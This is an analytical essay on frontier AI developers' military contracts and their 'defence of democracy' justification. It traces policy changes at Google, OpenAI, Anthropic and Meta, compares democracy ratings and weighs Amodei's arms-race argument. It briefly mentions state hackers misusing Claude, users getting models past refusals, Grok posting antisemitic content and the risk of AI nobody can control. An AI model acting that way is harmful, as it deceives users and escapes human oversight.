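# Military AI as the defence of democracy: the developers' argument, its consistency, and who gets access

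## What is claimed when military AI is presented as the defence of democracy?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models supply them to armed forces and intelligence agencies. They tend to give the same reason, which is that authoritarian states will use this technology for war and espionage, so democracies need it too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave this reason on 26 February in the opening sentence of *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called it a matter of "existential importance" that the United States and its fellow democracies defend themselves with AI and use it to defeat their "autocratic adversaries". The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon. At the time, it was pressing Anthropic to drop two limits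 on the military use of Claude.

The sentence reads like a single belief. It contains three, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

One claim is factual: AI will shift military power. Amodei's use of the word "existential" commits him to a strong version of this. If AI only made staff work quicker, supplying it to democracies would be useful but hardly a matter of survival. Many people are confident that some shift is coming, but there is much less confidence about its size. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a law thesis by a serving member of the US armed forces, reports no agreement on how AI will affect national security, though it treats the effect as a question of when rather than whether. That falls short of "existential". The strong version also needs one side to be ahead,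 since a gain that reached both sides equally would favour neither.

Another claim is that democracies are morally entitled to these tools and autocracies are not. Amodei does not argue for this, and many of his readers would not ask him to, but it needs a reason, and there are at least two. Voters can dismiss a government that misuses its power, and courts and legislatures can stop it before the next election. A country can keep one of these safeguards while the other weakens. Amodei also limits what democratic governments may do with AI. He refuses to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance, which he considers incompatible with democratic values, or for fully autonomous weapons, chiefly because he considers them too unreliable today.

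The remaining claim, which gets the least attention, is the practical one that a private company can tell democracies from autocracies and control which of them benefits from its product. The evidence in the statement is Anthropic's own account of what it has done. The company says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and that it shut down CCP-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. The cyberattacks are evidence both for and against the claim, because Anthropic stopped the attackers, but only after they had evidently gained access to Claude. Amodei also writes that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. He is therefore claiming that Anthropic decides who gets the model and on what general terms, not that it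 judges each thing the customer then does with it.

People accept some of these claims and reject others. A pacifist can agree that AI will change war but deny that anyone should be armed with it. An official may demand "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. That official can accept all the factual and moral claims but deny that a supplier is entitled to set limits. Someone who thinks the military value of AI is exaggerated may still want to keep AI from dictatorships.

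### One model, many jobs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A developer trains a very large neural network on text and computer code, then trains it further to follow instructions. The model is general-purpose because users can describe the task they want done in ordinary language, so the developer doesn't have to build it for a particular task.

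Amodei says that US national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The same model can move between such tasks without any change to its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Only the text it receives changes, and perhaps the software tools its operators have connected it to. An analyst might ask it to translate an intercepted letter, then add two hundred field reports and ask which of them mention the same lorry, which is intelligence analysis. For planning, a colleague might give it a list of aircraft, distances and fuel stocks and ask for a schedule, with the points at which it is likely to fail. A third user might give it a server's source code and ask for a flaw that would let an outsider in.

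This is what makes such a model dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes. Bowne calls AI the "quintessential" case. He contrasts it with older military technology, much of which governments paid for and developed for their own security needs. Commercial companies mostly fund and develop AI, for civilian customers. The state therefore has to buy it from them, which is why a company's chief executive is in a position to make the defence-of-democracy argument.

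The term can also mean usable for both defence and attack, as the flawed server shows. Finding the flaw takes the same work whether the finder then repairs it or exploits it. A supplier therefore cannot deliver a frontier model with only its harmless capabilities. If it wants to permit translation and forbid something else, the limit has to come from something other than the product itself.

### Where a company can set a limit

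A contract can limit how a customer uses a model. It binds one named customer and both sides negotiate it, so a company can agree different terms with a defence ministry and a bank. Anthropic's two exceptions are limits of this kind. Amodei writes that the company's contracts with the Department have never included those uses. To enforce a contract, somebody must notice a breach and be willing to act on it, which is hard for a supplier whose model runs on a classified network that few of its staff can see.

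A usage policy is broader than a contract. It sets out what customers may do with the company's models, and it usually applies to everyone who has not negotiated other terms. The company writes the policy and can change it without anyone else's agreement, so it can tighten or loosen the rules quickly. Like a contract, the policy is hard to enforce, though when the models run on the company's own servers, the company can at least look for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

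Training, by contrast, acts on the model itself. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests when they are made, without anyone having to consult a document. These refusals are imperfect, because users sometimes get a model to comply anyway, and a model given only a small part of a task may have no way of identifying the purpose of the whole. A developer can also train a separate version for a particular buyer, and Amodei counts custom models for national security customers among Anthropic's achievements. What the public version of Claude refuses is therefore weak evidence of what a government's version refuses.

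A company's published policy may thus forbid a use that a private contract allows, and its model may refuse a use that the contract allows. Any claim that a developer "does not permit" a use needs to specify whether the restriction is in the policy, the contract or the model.

### Which states count as democracies

Amodei's sentence divides the world into democracies and autocratic adversaries but gives no criteria for the division. Political scientists have classified countries as democracies or autocracies for decades, and two of their yearly ratings are especially useful here.

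V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute to its ratings of elections, courts, media and much else. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, rely chiefly on its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the strength of the checks on the executive. They also sort countries into four types:

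- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or enough fairness, to meet the standard of democracy.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms.
- A liberal democracy does all that and adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law.

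The seven countries that matter most to the argument stood as follows at the end of 2025, according to Nord and colleagues.

| Country | Type | Index | World rank (of 179) | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 0.69 | 30 | In decline since 2020, largely in freedom of expression and the media |
| Israel | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 0.59 | 48 | Ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2023 |
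| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 0.57 | 51 | Ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2025 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 105 | Down 0.31 since 2008 |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 0.09 | 151 | No shift under way |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 155 | No shift under way |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 171 | No shift under way |

"Possibly liberal" means that the margin of error reaches into the higher category.

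Freedom House, a US organisation, measures something slightly different: the rights that people enjoy in practice. As Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) explains, it gives each country up to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 40 on political rights and 60 on civil liberties, and from these totals derives a status of Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The United States scored 81 and is Free, India 62 and Partly Free, China 9 and Not Free. In Freedom House's *Israel* that country is Free with 73. Freedom House's *Qatar* has a score of 25 and Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) one of 18, both Not Free. India lost a point during the year and the United States lost three. The other four did not move. (A third rating, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, also takes in political participation and political culture, as Pew Research Center (2026)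 notes.)

The United States is the democracy that Amodei names, and its V-Dem index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57. V-Dem's steering committee says this was about three times the next-largest drop in any country over the same period. Freedom House gives the United States its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, and attributes this to gridlock in Congress, unilateral claims of executive power, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption.

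In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object that the lines between the four types are arbitrary, and that countries on either side of a line may be much alike. That objection is fair, and it makes the United States' loss of the label "liberal democracy" weaker evidence than the drop in its index score. But the same four critics call the American fall the big story of the year and the largest annual decline in the country's history.

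It bears directly on the moral claim. Nord and colleagues find the electoral side of American democracy stable so far, but their measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in over a century. The case for arming democracies has changed little if it rests on voters' ability to remove the government, but it was weaker at the end of 2025 than a year before if it rests on other institutions' ability to stop the government in the meantime. The United States still rates far above China, at 0.57 to 0.04 on one scale and 81 to 9 on the other, so neither set of ratings supports treating the two governments as equivalent. But democratic safeguards can weaken after a government signs a contract, so developers cannot treat "democracy" as a permanent property of a customer.

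The phrase "autocratic adversaries" also fits the ratings poorly. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar, where hereditary rulers hold final authority, are rated much closer to China than to any democracy in the table, but neither is an adversary of the United States in the way that China is. The indexes also classify India differently. V-Dem rates it an autocracy and Freedom House puts it in the middle group, so a company with a "democracies only" rule would first have to choose an index.

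Both ratings also focus on how a state governs its own population. Freedom House excludes conditions in Gaza and the West Bank from Israel's score and examines those territories separately, as does V-Dem. This is sensible for that purpose, but a state uses much of its military technology on people who have no vote there, and a high score is no evidence about how its army fights abroad.

### Three tests

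If defending democracy is the real reason companies develop military AI, and not just the most presentable one, their actions should reflect it. Three questions help to check whether they do.

A developer that condemns a use of AI in China should also refuse it to Washington and allied governments, or else name the safeguard that makes the use acceptable there and show that it works. Saying "they are a democracy" is only part of an answer if that safeguard has weakened.

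*Do actual uses fit the stated purpose?* Intelligence analysis and operational planning can help defend a democracy under attack, but they can equally support a raid, a deportation programme or a war of choice. A supplier that raises no objection to particular operations has justified working with a customer, but each use still needs to be checked against the supplier's stated purpose.

If access to military AI depends on how democratic a country is, Britain should get better access than India, and the Gulf monarchies should be refused much as China is. Access might instead depend on alliance with the United States, on money, or on the nationality of the user. There may be a respectable case for favouring American allies, since an alliance that includes autocracies can still protect democracies. But that is an argument about alliances, and a company that relies on it should tell its customers,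 its staff and the public that it is supporting an alliance.

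## How did AI developers come to accept military work, and what reasons did they give?

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all developers of frontier models. Seven years earlier, Google had given up a Pentagon contract after its staff protested. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's usage policy still banned military use outright.

Developers relaxed their older bans in two ways. OpenAI and Google rewrote their general rules, which removed the old prohibition for every customer. Anthropic and Meta, which makes the Llama models, kept their prohibitions but exempted selected governments. Only the exemptions distinguish between armies, as the defence-of-democracy argument requires.

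### Google's pledge and what it left open

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published a set of AI principles.

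In its AI principles, Google promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". But it said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, to help keep service members and civilians safe. It did not mention democracies or adversaries. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the pledge.

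A rule about a technology's main purpose works better for a missile guidance system than for a frontier model, which has no main purpose. Even Maven is a doubtful case, because software that picks out vehicles in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, and whether it "directly facilitates" injury depends on what the operator does next.

Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025. The new text is in *Responsible AI*, a post by James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", and said they believed "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

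They never mention weapons or surveillance. Google now promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The 2018 list already contained both of those tests, along with two specific prohibitions, on weapons and on surveillance, that Google has since removed. The company can now weigh up a weapons project that it would once have had to refuse.

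### OpenAI: from readability to democratic values

OpenAI's original rule was much stricter than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, it prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that the company had then removed the words "military and warfare" without announcing it. The new rule prohibited using the service to "harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

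OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it "clearer" and "more readable". A spokesman, Niko Felix, added that people find broad principles easier to remember. He later told The Intercept by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new wording allowed it to discuss them. This is a reasonable point, since a ban on all military work also bans helping a military agency protect civilian networks. But it does not explain why OpenAI lifted the ban for every army instead of writing an exception.

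Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that OpenAI's emphasis had moved from safety to legality. Developing weapons and waging war are lawful to various extents, so a policy based on legal compliance permits a great deal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that a ban only on weapons would let OpenAI support the operational systems around them.

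Other companies soon gave OpenAI's models a route into classified work. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, installed GPT-4 in its cloud for top-secret government data in May 2024. In August, Microsoft and Palantir, which sells data-analysis and targeting software to armed forces, agreed to offer their AI services as one package to US military and intelligence agencies, as Fortune (2024) reported.

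OpenAI published its general case for military work on 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies "should continue to take the lead in AI development" because the technology can strengthen democratic values or undermine them. The company also wanted to help set the norms for using AI in national security. It promised a formal internal review of every proposed use and listed some it would welcome, including logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. Its policies still barred everyone from using its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

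The wish to set norms from inside is a serious reason to accept military work. A company that refuses all such work has no say in how armies use AI, and a less careful supplier may take its place. But outsiders cannot see whether the influence is real. OpenAI's own teams conduct the review, so the public cannot tell whether it has turned any customers away.

Six weeks later, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military hardware. According to Anduril's release (2024), which also invokes the race with China, the companies would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's equipment and Lattice software to defend US and allied personnel against drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tied the deal to democratic values and the protection of American troops. Anduril wrote on social media that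 "America needs to win."

Protecting soldiers from an incoming drone is among the most defensible kinds of military work, because the target is a machine and the people who benefit are under attack. But it fits awkwardly with OpenAI's rule against destroying property, which the company had restated in October. The Washington Times (2024) quotes Anduril's aim of helping US systems "detect, assess and respond" to aerial threats in real time, and one way to respond to a drone, which is property, is to destroy it. Either OpenAI's part stops at detection and assessment, or the company does not count self-defence as destroying property. Its published rule allows both readings. Suchman's prediction looked right in less than a year.

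### Anthropic and Meta: exceptions for chosen customers

In June 2024 Anthropic announced its first exceptions, which would let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, according to its *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*. The examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving warning of military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. All other restrictions stayed, including those on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The company's reason, which emphasised peace more than any other these developers gave, was that AI could change how "elected governments serve their constituents and promote peace and security".

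A later version of Anthropic's policy, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), comes closer than any other company's text to making the moral claim about democracy a rule. It lists what the company considers before relaxing a restriction, including the "degree of independent and democratic oversight" of the agency and its use of AI. This criterion concerns the safeguards around a particular customer, which is better than asking only whether the customer's country holds elections. But it is one of five considerations, it has no threshold, and Anthropic alone decides whether an agency meets it.

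The exceptions grew. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services agreed to make Claude available to US intelligence and defence agencies inside Palantir's platform, on systems accredited for classified data. Palantir's announcement discusses speed, efficiency and better-informed decisions, but does not mention democracy. According to The Washington Times (2025), Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified users, in June 2025 and expected agencies to use them for operational support and strategic planning as well as analysis. That October Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing one unnamed source, reported a plan to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations with a human in the loop. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, but Amodei's statement of February 2026 lists operational planning and cyber operations among the ways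 national security agencies already use Claude.

So within two years an exception for intelligence analysis had grown into permission to take part in operations. Anthropic may have complied with the wording of its 2024 text, which forbade "malicious" cyber operations and might not cover those a government had authorised. But in March 2026 its help page still gave foreign intelligence analysis as the only example of a permitted exception, so anyone relying on that page would have badly underestimated what the company had agreed to.

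Meta's exemption is wider and its prohibition harder to enforce. Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta publishes its trained parameters and anyone can run and modify it. Meta's policy for Llama 3 banned uses in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but in November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US agencies working on defence, and their contractors, could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) describes uses ranging from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

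Meta kept the ban for everyone else and repeated it in its 2025 policy for Llama 4. Its policy therefore allows the US Army uses that it forbids to most other armies. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* reports that Chinese researchers with military ties adapted an older Llama model despite the ban.

The list of exempted governments has since grown. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined it in late 2024. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. He calls the new countries "key democratic US allies", which makes both democracy and alliance with the US conditions for access. He also says that Meta will consider more countries in consultation with the US government, which gives Washington a say in which democracies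 may use Llama for defence.

European companies make the same argument. Helsing, a German defence company founded in 2021, presents its products as AI to protect democracies, and in February 2025 it announced a partnership with Mistral, the leading French developer of general-purpose models. Helsing has worked in defence from the start and had no ban on military work to lift, so in its case the argument cannot be an excuse for a change of mind.

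### The Pentagon agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" across a variety of mission areas (CDAO, 2025). In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. OpenAI's award had become public a month earlier, and DefenseScoop reported that the Department had described its purpose as prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". According to the July announcement, the Department already had access to AI models through several of its data platforms. One of them is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme that Google had left.

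A ceiling is the most the Department may spend, and the company may receive much less. Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype agreement, a type of contract exempt from the ordinary procurement rules. Kelly (2025), an executive in Google's public sector business, presented Google's award as a continuation of a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon".

xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the newcomer. Its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler only days before, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, noted. The company said that it was excited "to contribute back to the country that made xAI uniquely possible", a line quoted in The Hill's *xAI scores Pentagon contract*. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Department to explain the choice. She raised Grok's misinformation and antisemitic posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and the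 possibility that Musk was profiting improperly from his time in government, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025).

Khlaaf's objection applied to all the suppliers. The Department had cited the models' commercial use as a reason to adopt them quickly. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she replied that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of the supplier's claims. If she is right, the Department was relaxing its standards at the same time as the companies were relaxing theirs.

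### The reasons side by side

The table sets out the reasons in the main announcements. A dash means that the company did not give a reason of that kind.

| Announcement | Adversary | Democracy | Norms or standards | Protecting people | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | — | AI can help "elected governments" | Better testing of models, with governments | Early warning, so that diplomacy can prevent conflict | — |
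| OpenAI, October 2024 | Unnamed "adversaries" | Democracies should lead | Setting norms for national security use | Deterrence, less harm to civilians | — |
| Clegg for Meta, November 2024 | China | American leadership serves the democratic world | An American open-source standard | Cyber defence, tracking terrorist finance | Wide adoption of American open models |
| Anduril with OpenAI, December 2024 | China | Democratic values, in Altman's remarks | — | US and allied troops facing drones | — |
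| Google, February 2025 | Unnamed rivals in a "global competition" | Democracies should lead | Cooperation between those who share values | AI that "protects people" | — |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Unnamed "authoritarian misuse" | Democracies must work together | Responsible adoption across defence | — | Invites agencies to contact its public sector team |

xAI's gratitude to the United States fits none of these columns.

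Only Meta and OpenAI named China, and OpenAI did so only when writing with Anduril. When OpenAI wrote alone, it spoke of democratic values without naming a rival, as Google did. Leaving the rival unnamed makes the argument more general but also harder to test, because nobody can check whether a company's conduct matches a threat it has not identified.

Anthropic's announcements became steadily more combative. In 2024 the company wrote about elected governments and peace, and in 2025 about protection against authoritarian misuse. In February 2026 Amodei wrote about defeating autocratic adversaries and named the CCP. The change may partly reflect the audience, since Amodei was writing during his company's dispute with the Department and had good reason to stress the company's loyalty.

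### Threat, politics or money

The companies explain the change by saying that the world became more dangerous. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the obvious evidence, and the war made defence against drones urgent. Oddly, it is not mentioned by Clegg, by Manyika and Hassabis, or in OpenAI's October statement. Clegg does cite a specific development, China's heavy investment in its own open models, but Google's "complex geopolitical landscape" could describe almost any year. China was already an authoritarian rival of the United States in 2018, when Google made its pledge, so only the rivalry's growth, or the growing military value of AI, could explain the reversal.

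If fear of authoritarian states had driven OpenAI's policy change in January 2024, the company would probably have mentioned it then. Felix instead talked about readability and DARPA, and OpenAI published its argument about democracies only nine months later. The explanation fits Anthropic better, since the company referred to elected governments when it announced its first exceptions.

Politics may also help explain the shift. Google dropped its pledge fifteen days after Donald Trump returned to office, and the view that the companies were courting a new president may partly explain its decision. It cannot explain the decisions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all changed their rules while Joe Biden was president. The Pentagon's desire to buy AI, an earlier and less partisan development, fits the timing better. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, Biden's deputy secretary of defence, called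 AI a key part of the Department's approach to innovation, though she thought most available products too immature to meet its ethical principles, as The Intercept reported. The memorandum of October 2024 then gave the companies an official framework to point to.

No company cites commercial gain as its reason for accepting military work. Within days of OpenAI's rewrite, Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open a lucrative defence market. Meta's commercial interest is less direct, since it does not charge the government for Llama as Anthropic does for Claude. Meta stood to gain if the world built on its models, and Clegg says openly that military use would help establish American open-source standards. Fortune (2024) counted thirteen uses of "open source" in his post and observed that Llama did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition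 of the term. National security also gave Meta a good argument in its dispute over that label.

The sums in the 2025 agreements look too small to have persuaded any developer to abandon its principles. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and the full $200 million would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024, about 65 times the ceiling of OpenAI's award. If Amodei's figure of several hundred million dollars is right, Anthropic lost more by cutting off CCP-linked firms than it could have earned from its Pentagon agreement.

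These comparisons are evidence against the idea that the companies changed their rules for the sake of one contract, but only weak evidence against a commercial explanation that includes later sales and competition. A prototype agreement can lead to larger orders, and on the day of its award xAI also joined the schedule from which the whole federal government buys. CDAO wrote of using "whole-of-government buying power". Competition matters because once one developer drops its ban, the others can no longer keep frontier models out of the armed forces by abstaining, and they lose a customer if they do.

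On this evidence, the appearance of a willing buyer once the models were good enough to sell explains the timing better than any change in the threat. This leaves open whether the companies believe what they say, since people often find good reasons for doing what also makes them money. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a company turning down money for the sake of the argument. The only such sum any of them has cited is Anthropic's lost revenue, and that figure comes from the company itself.

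## Does the argument that democracies must lead in AI go through?

The argument could be sound even if it serves the interests of the companies making it. Most of their announcements are too short to test, but Amodei has set out his reasoning at length, first in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies the same reasoning to US policy on China.

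All three texts concern what Amodei calls "powerful AI", which did not exist when he wrote them. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. In January he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Autocrats need people to carry out surveillance and repression, and people sometimes refuse.
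2. Powerful AI could do this work without them. It could also let one country dominate others militarily.
3. AI that helps to build its successor may make a lead self-reinforcing, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.
4. Only comparably powerful AI can protect a country against powerful AI.
5. Democracies, kept within limits, are safer holders of this power than autocracies.
6. A coalition of democracies should therefore lead. Anthropic's paper sets the target at 12 to 24 months.

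In *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei called the coalition plan an "entente". The democracies would secure their own supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then share the benefits of AI with any country that supported them, until the remaining adversaries had more to gain by joining than by competing. In 2026 Amodei added that a dominant coalition could defend itself against autocracies and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses".

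### People who refuse orders

Amodei gives no historical cases for his claim that enforcers can limit repression by refusing orders, but some exist. In October 1989 East German security forces let a huge demonstration in Leipzig go ahead, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. That spring Xu Qinxian, a Chinese army commander, had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party imprisoned him, other officers took over, and the army fired on the crowds. Refusal does limit repression, but a government can overcome it without AI if it can replace the people who refuse.

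For a ruler to do without people's cooperation, AI would have to replace both those who watch the population and those who make arrests. Surveillance is easier to automate. Amodei describes a system that reads a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. Arrests and shootings require people or physical machines, and he says that most weapons in use in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. Even a drone army would need people to build it, maintain it and run its data centres. AI would therefore reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, but probably not to zero. Even this weaker claim is alarming, and Amodei applies it to democracies as well, which is why he wants limits on them too.

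It is harder to defend the step from the danger of AI-enabled repression to the claim that democracies must lead in AI. According to Anthropic, Chinese state security has already used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang for repression on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. If so, Beijing does not need the world's best model to repress its own citizens, and an American model that is a year ahead will not free them. Amodei accepts much of this, writing that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China and that several evenly matched powers could each oppress their own people.

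A lead could help Chinese citizens only if democracies used it to put pressure on their government. Amodei does want democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Some readers will think that a worthy aim, but it isn't defence in the ordinary sense, and the CCP would almost certainly see it as a threat to its rule. Anthropic has a better argument about third countries. It says that China exports surveillance technology to other autocrats. A strong American position in those markets might leave those autocrats with fewer such tools, but that depends on what American companies sell there instead.

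### Whether a lead would grow by itself

More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better training methods and better models. Those models then help develop the next generation. Part of this is already happening. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But the figure comes from Anthropic, and writing code is only part of research.

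For a lead to grow, the leader must gain more from this loop than its followers gain by copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. Copying, published research, stolen secrets and training on American models' outputs all help them keep up. On these estimates, about half of the American advantage leaks away, which is poor evidence that a lead keeps growing by itself. It is better evidence for Anthropic's policy, since stopping every leak would roughly double the gap and take it into the 12-to-24-month range, although no government is likely to manage that.

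Amodei and his company also disagree about what kind of contest this is. He warns of a "runaway advantage" that others may find difficult to overcome. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest. In a continuing contest, a country can recover from falling six months behind, so the case for urgency is weaker. But if one side can win outright, the side that thinks it is losing has a strong reason to steal, sabotage or attack while it still can.

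Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. He finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Anthropic answers that frontier AI will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years", but it gives no example of an army that has done so.

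### Nuclear weapons and other defences

Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough to deter an AI-armed conqueror. Powerful AI might help an attacker find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons still worked, a government might hesitate to use them against a drone swarm, including one that could conquer the country, and there might never be a clear moment to respond to a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. Amodei admits that all of this may be infeasible, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on nuclear deterrence.

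China can make this precautionary argument too. If an American lead could expose Chinese submarines, Beijing has the same reason to be afraid, and it has nuclear weapons with which to act on that fear. Amodei mentions in a footnote that different views of the deterrent's strength could be destabilising. He doesn't count this among the risks of seeking "predominance", though it may be the largest.

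He answers the suggestion that drones can stop drones and better cyberdefence can stop cyberattacks by saying that such defences will need comparably powerful AI. His best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic says that access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026, let Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. His reply is weaker for propaganda, because a free press and a law against a manipulative product are also defences, and neither requires a frontier model.

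Even if the reply is right in every case, it supports keeping up, not being 12 to 24 months ahead, because a defender with comparable AI has what it needs according to the argument. Amodei argues that parity cannot last because AI will build better AI, so any small lead would keep growing. The military case for being ahead therefore relies on this premise, which has the least evidence of any in the argument.

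The argument also depends on which democracy leads. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, every laboratory at the frontier is American. Other democracies, even as coalition partners, would then depend on decisions made by the US government and American laboratories. In practice, the claim that democracies are safer holders of this power would be a claim about the United States, where V-Dem recorded the country's steepest annual decline in democracy in 2025.

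### Is the race itself the danger?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, replied to *Machines of Loving Grace* in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the entente plan leads to a suicidal race, because developers are much closer to building AI that outperforms people at everything than to knowing how to control it. In his view, it makes little difference which country wins if the winner cannot control what it builds. He proposed that each country ban uncontrollable systems in its own interest and compete instead on AI tools that people can control.

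Tegmark can accept almost all of Amodei's fears about dictators, but he adds that a democracy's good institutions are no use if nobody controls the system. Amodei acknowledges a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states, but argues that a lead gives democracies a "buffer" of time to take care. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. The disagreement is largely about how long it takes to learn to control such systems. A good lead might cover one or two years, but no lead that anyone has proposed would cover ten.

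Talk of an AI race may also be partly creating it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked on AI risk at Cambridge, distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that rhetoric alone can make governments feel insecure and make dialogue harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and warned that American claims about such a race could help to start one.

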